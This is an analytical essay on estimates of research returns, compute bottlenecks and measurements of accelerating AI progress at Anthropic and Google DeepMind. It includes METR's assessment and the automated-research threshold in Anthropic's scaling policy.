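Forecasts of runaway progress assume that εr is above 1, meaning that better software can keep up as findings get harder to make. Published estimates of r, the returns to research, run from about 0.3 to 4. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as better software and how much past progress came from extra chips.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

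Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halves every 9 months, while research effort doubles every 12.6 months. Efficiency then doubles 1.4 times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.4.

The answer depends heavily on which measure of efficiency is used to calculate r. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1 based on software efficiency and research inputs both tripling each year. They also list other published rates of efficiency growth. With the same inputs, the rate for small training runs, 1.5-fold a year, would make r about 0.4, and the rate for all software improvements together, tenfold a year, would make it about 2.1.

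Research effort is also hard to measure. Labs publish little about their research staff, so analysts often count the people who publish papers in a field instead. But language models also use ideas from computer vision, and a count of language-model researchers leaves out the people who developed those ideas. If the number of researchers in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the number working on language models, the count overstates the growth in effort, and the estimate of r is too low.

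### Estimates by field

Eth and Davidson collected estimates from six areas. Epoch AI made the first five.

| Field | Central estimate of r | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computing power needed for training, 2012–2022 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of data needed for training |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Chess programs that do not use deep learning |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | Programs that solve the puzzles |
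| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | Programs that find the optimum |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Speed on very large problems |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant case, because it uses deep learning, as today's leading AI systems do. Epoch AI measured effort by counting everyone who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. The 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, but Eth and Davidson think the true uncertainty is wider, since the author count may not accurately measure research input. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from comparing a median improvement of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

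The image-recognition estimate is also for the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. OpenAI measured both kinds of compute for image recognition and found that they fell at nearly the same rate, with training compute halving every 16 months and the compute needed to run a system halving every 15.

The estimates leave out fine-tuning, tools and most gains in capability, so Eth and Davidson then raise them. Correcting each omission might double r, and their best guess for r becomes roughly 1 to 4. Holding hardware constant lowers it to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30 to 60 per cent.

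A later Forethought paper, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, sets out each adjustment behind the median of 1.2 in its simulation:

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools improve too | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
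| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The 9/16 comes from two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found 16 months. The factor of 2 for capability is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The final r would be about 1.0 with 1.7 and about 1.5 with 2.5. Without the two upward adjustments, r would be only 0.4.

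### A calculation from one lab's inputs

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill first estimated returns to research by counting authors, as Epoch AI did. Their central values are 1.26 for computer vision (90 per cent interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* relies on these estimates for its conclusion that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. When Ho and Whitfill allowed for computing power, their results were less favourable to an explosion.

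The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, but there is reason to doubt the estimates. Averaged over the three fields, the exponent on research effort is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6. That is hard to believe, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill attribute this to limited data and hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone.

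They also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since the release of ChatGPT. In continuous growth rates per year:

- Staff grew at 0.85, or about 2.3-fold a year.
- Computing power grew at 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year.
- Software efficiency grew at 1.1, or about threefold a year.

To combine staff and computing power into one measure of effort, Ho and Whitfill weighted them by their shares of research spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing power for research and $700 million on salaries, which gives computing a share of 59 per cent. A broader accounting, which includes employees' shares in the company, gives about 75 per cent. They settled on two thirds. Research effort then grew at

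(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96.

In that calculation, people and chips grow together, but in a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows. If labour has a one-third weight, doubling it raises research effort by 26 per cent (2^(1/3) = 1.26), and the returns to labour alone are a third of the returns to both inputs. That reduces 0.96 to 0.32, the language-model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63, and the computer-vision estimate from 1.26 to 0.42. Only the top of the language-model interval stays above 1, at 1.07.

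The growth equation holds chips fixed, so the condition εr > 1 should use these lower figures. But they depend on the weight given to labour. With a weight of 0.55, which Greenblatt uses for Anthropic, the language-model estimate would be 1.04.

Forethought's two deductions for fixed hardware (0.75 and 9/16) together leave 42 per cent of the original r, not much more than the third that Ho and Whitfill leave. So the two groups largely agree about how much fixed hardware lowers r. Most of the gap between 1.2 and 0.42 comes from Forethought's upward adjustments for capability, fine-tuning and tools, which nearly triple r. Ho and Whitfill are unsure which way such an adjustment should go, because smarter researchers might contribute far more than extra ones, but intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency.

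### Whether researchers can replace chips

Cutting r to a third assumes that labour and computing power substitute for each other moderately well, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu show that σ can matter more than r. The table gives their conditions for an explosion once AI can do all the research, where r is the return when labour and computing power grow together.

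| Substitution between labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | r × labour's weight above 1 |
| Poor (σ below 1) | Findings get easier to make as software improves (β below 0) |

Poor substitution caps research effort, so an explosion would require findings to get easier over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If findings did get easier, human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI.

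The ceiling on research effort can still be high. If labour and computing power have equal weights and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research effort. If σ is 0.8, it can multiply effort by up to 16. A lab in the second case could speed up for a long time before a shortage of chips stopped it.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded to prices. For a lab that minimizes its costs, σ is the percentage rise in computing power per researcher when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of computing. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, a lab should buy far more computing power per researcher. If they are poor substitutes, the ratio should barely move, because each researcher needs a certain amount of computing power at any price.

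Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, and wages from financial statements where available and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and similar sources. They priced computing power at the rental rate of the chips each lab probably used.

Whitfill and Wu first measure computing power directly and estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). This suggests that chips and researchers are good substitutes. Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it uses the lab's research computing divided by the computing power of a full training run. The estimate of σ is then −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow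 negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. If they were buying calculations, they were spending more on something that had become cheaper, as one would expect if computing power substitutes well for researchers. If they were buying large experiments, they were spending more on something whose price had risen faster than wages, presumably because they could not do without it.

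The second version has some statistical support, because adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if raw computing power were the right input. But the second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI's research computing was a third of its training computing in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year, in effect assuming that the number of large experiments had never changed. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

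### Replies to the computing objection

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why fixed hardware might not stop an explosion. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Labs can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Abundant AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Research could also move towards prompting, fine-tuning and tools, which need less computing power.

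The argument about cheaper experiments works only if experiments at the old scale remain informative. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms make an experiment and a full training run cheaper by the same proportion. A lab that uses the savings to train a more capable model also needs larger experiments, so it can't run more of them than before.

Learning from small experiments has a similar limit. A lab that can learn from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-time gain that doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, down to a millionth of full size and beyond. Shifting to work that needs fewer chips avoids this problem, as long as that work keeps producing progress. Eth and Davidson concede that all these workarounds could slow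 research and substantially reduce r.

### The estimates made in 2026

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli estimates r from the falling cost of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers a lab can run. His main evidence is that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Because this figure comes from a few models over a short period, he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets a growth rate of 0.92. Dividing that by the growth rate of staff at leading labs, 0.86, gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

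His other condition is that AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Recent progress meets this condition more comfortably, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations. The growth rate of efficiency matters most. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli leaves computing power for experiments out of the model, so his r doesn't account for fixed chips. Applying Ho and Whitfill's cut would reduce it to about 0.36.

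One of the four efficiency estimates, from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, is far below the others. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of the size of the training run. If only that part continued on fixed hardware, efficiency would grow at 0.09 a year and r would be about 0.1.

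That reading may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found methods suited to ever larger training runs because they were planning such runs. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that work well with the chips it has, and academic groups already do this to some extent.

### From human effort to AI effort

The best evidence for the growth equation comes from whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Effort at AI labs has grown much faster, but full automation could cause a far larger jump than even the labs have experienced. Forethought's simulation multiplies labour by 900 at once and holds the number of chips fixed. At OpenAI's recent rate of hiring, a 900-fold increase in staff would take eight years, and its computing power would grow about 33,000-fold in that time if it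 kept growing at its recent rate.

The equation also doesn't limit how much work a lab can do in parallel. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately, but real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and often need the result of one before they can start the next.

In July 2026, METR published a direct test of the returns to AI effort, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly, with each one per cent speedup costing about $2,500. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, and newer models may do better. Still, they suggest that an r estimated from human effort may be too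 high for AI effort. But Eth and Davidson point to one advantage of AI effort, that copies of an AI could coordinate more easily than people do.

These doubts matter less for the next year than for the next decade. To tell whether the pace is rising now, an evaluator needs to know the returns to slightly more effort at today's lab. Recent data from that lab are a reasonable guide once the evaluator has separated out the effect of new chips. But forecasting what happens after a 900-fold jump requires assuming that the same r holds far beyond anything researchers have observed.

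### Putting the estimates through the condition

The table shows whether four estimates satisfy εr > 1. The ε value of 0.56 is Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, which is probably too high. The value of 1 applies once AI does all the research.

| Estimate | r | ε needed | εr if ε is 0.56 | εr if ε is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: OpenAI's inputs, with chips fixed | 0.32 | 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
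| Low: language-model papers, with chips fixed | 0.63 | 1.6 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Middle: Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| High: language-model papers, no allowance for fixed chips | 1.89 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.89 |

If the low estimates are right, progress at a lab that stopped adding staff and chips would slow down, whether its multiplier was 2 or 20. If the high estimate is right, the lab's progress would accelerate slightly, even now. But that estimate attributes to researchers all the progress that the growing supply of chips made possible.

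On the middle estimate, the lab's software progress would slow down today and speed up only slightly after full automation. With β = 0.5 and a software pace of g = 1, an εr of 1.07 makes the pace rise by 3.5 per cent a year, which no evaluator could detect.

Forethought's r of 1.2 is also a middle estimate, but it requires a different ε because Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. On that scale, ε is 0.28 instead of 0.56, so εr is 0.34 today. Even Forethought's highest value for r, 3.6, would raise εr only to about 1.0. After full automation, the median r of 1.2 is above the threshold.

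So a single measurement from 2026 implies self-acceleration only if r is near the top of the published range or ε has risen well above 0.56. The current ε could be close to 1 if most of the gain in uplift came from the latest models, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect. Tadepalli's estimate would then be near the threshold, but both low estimates would still be far below it.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

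Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistics on the existing data will not settle the question and that labs should run experiments. In one, labs would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software, which would directly measure how much progress depends on chips. Another would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, labs can rely on small experiments, and fixed hardware limits progress less. Testing this at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford. A third experiment would separate the gains due to better training data from those due to better algorithms.

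Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying each team's labour as well as its computing power. A lab could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of reassigning people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

The three answers would give a rough estimate of σ. If managers expect 1.3 times the progress from doubling either input alone, an answer of about 1.69 (1.3 × 1.3) for doubling both would suggest that σ is about 1. A higher answer, such as 2, would mean that each input is worth much more with the other, so σ is below 1 and a shortage of chips would eventually stop an explosion. A lower answer would suggest that one input can easily replace the other, so σ is above 1. These answers would be opinions, with the same weaknesses as other staff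 surveys, but managers who divide budgets between people and chips have to make such judgements anyway.

Labs could supply some of the missing information without new experiments by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and how much computing power they used to train models released since 2024. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

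## What repeated measurements have shown

Anthropic tracks its own progress with AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every new model gets a score, so the company can compare its pace this year with its pace in earlier years. The resulting pace ratio can show that progress has accelerated, but not why. Calculating it doesn't require anyone to fill in a survey or work without AI.

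### From test scores to a pace ratio

Developers stop using tests that have become too easy, so an old model and a new one may have few tests in common. The index therefore analyses all the scores together. It gives each AI model a capability value, which is the model's score on the index, and each test a difficulty value, using the values that best predict the actual test scores.

To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time, picks a date when the trend may have changed, and fits one straight line before that date and another after it:

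pace ratio = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year. METR's pace ratio of 1.9 implies that the slope was about 15 points a year before the break. On the public index, 6.5 points correspond to 2.7 times as much training compute. If Anthropic's points are worth the same, its models' yearly gain was once equivalent to a 10-fold increase in training compute and is now equivalent to an 84-fold increase.

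Dividing the slopes makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Suppose three models, released six months apart, solve 50, 75 and 90 per cent of a large set of tasks. To convert these percentages into capabilities, the analyst has to assume how task difficulty is distributed.

| Assumed distribution of difficulty | Gain from 50% to 75% | Gain from 75% to 90% | Pace ratio |
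|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (very few extremely hard tasks) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| Logistic (a few more) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| Cauchy (many more) | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.1 |

The same test results could therefore indicate a slight slowdown, a steady pace or a doubling.

### A model above the line

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its index had started rising faster. It attributed the gain to discoveries by human researchers, not to help from AI. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored close to the old trend. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so an analyst who counts only record-setting models would leave it out.

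An imaginary series shows how much such choices matter. A lab's models have long gained 15 points a year. After a possible break, the lab releases a model every two months. The first two are exactly on the old line, and the third is 5 points above it, equal to four months of progress at the old pace. A line fitted from the break through these three models rises at 21 points a year, a pace ratio of 1.43. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth model.

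| Fourth model | Slope after the break | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|
| On the old line | 18 | 1.20 |
| 5 points above it | 22 | 1.47 |
| 10 points above it | 26 | 1.73 |

The fourth model in the top row scores lower than the third, just as Opus 4.7 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview. If the analyst leaves out the fourth model, the ratio stays at 1.43.

Another problem, shown in the middle row, is that a one-off jump can look like a faster pace for a long time. The third and fourth models are both 5 points above the old line, so the lab made a single jump and then went back to gaining 15 points a year. If all its later models also stay 5 points above the line, the fitted ratio is still 1.40 one year after the break and 1.23 after two years. Mythos Preview might have been such a jump, because it belongs to a new class of models larger than the Opus line, and a lab can introduce a larger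 class only occasionally.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had more data when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

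METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date a model from the day most employees got access to it. This makes the series more up to date than one based on public releases, because a model may help with research for months before it is released, if it ever is. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

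In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark data are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration and with nearly a tripling of the pace.

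Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make a scale based partly on competitors' models a worse measure of Anthropic's progress.

The unreleased models weakened the case for a single jump. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks they make it untenable to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the pace had otherwise not changed, though he notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

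The data also fit a jump combined with a faster pace. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change in slope came ten weeks later to give researchers time to use the model. Both figures are well below 1.9 but still indicate a real acceleration. dprkay produced them informally, by having Claude Opus 5.5 modify the graph, and warns that the pattern could be noise.

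Here too, the slope depends on the choice of model line. dprkay gets a slope of almost 35 points a year without Mythos models, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos models. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones at that rate for long without overtaking them. They may be catching up because Anthropic can now train them on the output of Mythos models, in which case the steeper slope is temporary.

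METR's overall judgement that the pace has roughly doubled, which most but not all of the team agreed with, also relies on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other labs go faster. METR thinks readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

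The redacted evidence might be stronger than the benchmark data, and METR had no financial reason to exaggerate it. But even the people who saw it found several plausible interpretations for much of it. The judgement is stronger evidence than a company's own announcement but weaker than a result other researchers can reproduce.

### Whether the pace is still rising

A pace ratio of 1.9 doesn't show that Anthropic's progress is still accelerating. In a fit with two straight lines, the pace can change only once, at the break.

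This fit gives little information about the future. Of the three imaginary labs whose pace doubled in a single week, the one whose boost fades averages 1.83 times its old pace over the first year after the jump, the one whose doubling lasts averages 2 times, and the one whose uplift grows averages 2.21 times. All three averages fall well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, although the labs' paces diverge widely later.

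An analyst could test whether the pace has kept rising by splitting the year since October 2025 in two and fitting a line to each half. dprkay guesses that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 after METR added the newest models, which fits this guess. But adding a model tends to change any estimate based on only a few, and each half of the year contains only a handful.

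The index could also fail to show a gradual acceleration. Developers write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and dprkay suspects that this may bias such an index towards straight lines. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. A gain in capability then raises the score only slightly, and the analyst has to infer the size of the gain from the few tasks that models still fail.

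METR's evidence about the near future comes mainly from inside Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If this is right, the boost is less likely to fade. But Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at the growing difficulty of making new findings, the supply of chips for experiments, or something else.

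### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, the doubling in pace consists of a factor of about 1.74 from AI and 1.15 from everything else. A series of benchmark scores can't show AI's share, because the scores can't separate a change in AI's contribution from a change in the pace without AI.

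METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Suppose the pace stayed at twice the old one while AI's contribution rose from a factor of 1.2 to 1.74. The contribution from other factors must then have fallen from 1.67 to 1.15. The line on the graph would be straight, even though AI had replaced most of what originally caused the acceleration.

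To separate the causes, METR needed records of the other inputs and accounts from people who knew how the work had changed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed, and METR calls its own estimate substantially uncertain.

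Another LessWrong contributor, nostalgebraist, gives a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The slope of the public index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's slope didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. So each company accelerated once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

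Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough. If nostalgebraist is right, the pace of progress can suddenly double and then hold steady without any help from AI. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before its own acceleration, so the explanation works only if the gains came from doing much more reasoning training rather than from starting it. Anthropic's training records could show whether that happened, but they aren't public.

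The same history is a reason to be cautious about any series that combines several companies. The frontier can speed up because a faster company has taken the lead, even if no company has changed its pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this effect in AI companies' revenue. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, but OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it, and this kind of acceleration must stop once Anthropic makes up nearly all of it.

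Tadepalli's objection to METR's 80 per cent figure concerns extra chips for experiments, but METR ruled out only training compute, which is used to produce the final models. Using Greenblatt's exponents, labour would account for 55 per cent of the extra software progress if labour and computing power for experiments grew by the same factor. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent would attribute 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

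Whether to credit AI with the extra chips depends on the question. Without AI, the lab might not have bought them, so AI is partly responsible for the progress they made possible. But the lab has to pay for chips however good its software gets, and it can't keep multiplying its spending for many years. Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one if the question is whether software can accelerate its own improvement on a fixed stock of hardware. METR's assessment can't settle the matter because METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its computing power. Anthropic dropped a planned check of the split between capabilities and safety research midway through.

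### Google DeepMind's steady index

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, found no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

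AI may be helping even if the index is steady, because its help may be offsetting new findings getting harder to make. But DeepMind's result shows that a lab can hand over most of its coding to AI without an obvious acceleration. AI writes more than half of the code at both companies, so inferring a pace ratio from that share would have given the wrong answer for at least one of them.

DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also scored above the company's trend line. DeepMind attributed the high score to more computing power and organisational investment, much as Anthropic had credited human research for Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's later models then made a lasting change look more likely. DeepMind may be where Anthropic was in April, or Argon may be a single jump. DeepMind's next few models will help show which.

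About a month later, DeepMind's chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). He used the term for AI that helps build its successors, a much looser definition than Anthropic's.

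Both statements can be true, because AI could be a major source of DeepMind's gains while the total gain each year stays the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of later models than those in the October report. The index measures the pace of progress, so his expert opinion about a cause neither confirms nor refutes the steady slope.

### Anthropic's threshold, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for automated research that Anthropic can reach in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of 5. Thorough tests on one date could establish that. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress,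 which must meet several conditions.

| Condition | Could one measurement of the speedup meet it? |
|---|---|
| Progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | Yes. This is a speedup multiplier of 2 for overall progress |
| Progress is twice as fast as the fastest extended progress observed without such help, over at least three model generations | No. This requires a record of earlier progress |
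| Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it | It could support an expectation, if combined with a theory of how the speedup will grow |
| Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, computing power or general productivity | Largely. A multiplier measures AI's contribution directly, and the policy asks only for plausibility |
| If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely | No. This requires a trend, or good estimates of ε and r |

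The policy defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in overall capability in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, together they produce a ninefold gain, and a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in a year.

Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could have taken the condition's earlier wording, from February, to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. The company ruled out that interpretation in April. Doubling overall progress takes a much higher productivity uplift. The median respondent in the company's February survey on Opus 4.6 already reported twice the usual productivity, so that one survey might have been enough to meet the condition if it had referred to productivity.

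Comparing recent progress with the fastest earlier progress guards against an unusually slow baseline. METR compared the recent slope with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledges may have been relatively slow for Anthropic. Suppose the company had once sustained 18 points a year for three model generations, above its average of about 15. Against that faster baseline, a current pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast, and the company would have to reach 36 to double it.

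The baseline also has to come from a time without significant help from AI. Anthropic's staff had a coding agent from early 2025, so AI may have contributed to progress in the later part of METR's baseline period. If so, the pace without AI was lower than 15 points a year, and the current pace is a larger multiple of it.

The last condition in the table excludes a lab whose pace has permanently doubled but is no longer rising. Of the three imaginary labs with a multiplier of 2, only Lab B might meet that condition.

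### Whether the summer models had crossed it

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had in mid-July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. The comparison was between research with and without AI on the same date, so it addressed the first condition in the table, not the historical one.

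The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

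Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The confidence interval that METR later published for the benchmark trend is 1.3 wide, more than forty times the difference between them. A company that reports only whether its best guess is above or below 2 leaves out how close the guess is to 2 and how uncertain it is.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which a lab can reach while people still do the most important parts of the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to those parts on its own.

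At the start of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that the company had already crossed it, because its pace had doubled and AI was plausibly responsible. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

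Cotra makes a reasonable case that the conditions about a doubled pace and AI's part in it are met, at least if METR's baseline is fast enough. The benchmark trend is consistent with a doubling, and the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible. There is less public evidence that the acceleration will grow, since the support for that claim comes from the redacted material and from forecasts. Anthropic relied on what it expected to happen, so it did not have to decide whether it had already observed a doubling.

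### Acting on a forecast or waiting for another measurement

Progress continues while a company waits for more data. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gain about 7 points in three months, a gain that used to take almost six months. Three more months would add only a few models to the series.

Even another year of measurements might not be enough to show whether progress is accelerating. In its second year after the jump, the imaginary lab with growing uplift moves 22 per cent faster on average than in its first, while the lab with the fading boost moves 13 per cent slower. If each year's pace has a standard error of 10 per cent, which is optimistic given the interval around METR's 1.9, the change between years has a standard error of about 14 per cent. An evaluator couldn't confidently tell either lab from one whose pace had stayed the same, even though the lab with growing uplift would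 by then be moving almost twice as fast as the other.

Forecasts have been unreliable too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. If METR is right about the doubling, these well-informed people underestimated it, and a rule based only on their expectations would have been triggered too late. A rule that can be triggered by either an observation or an expectation is therefore safer.

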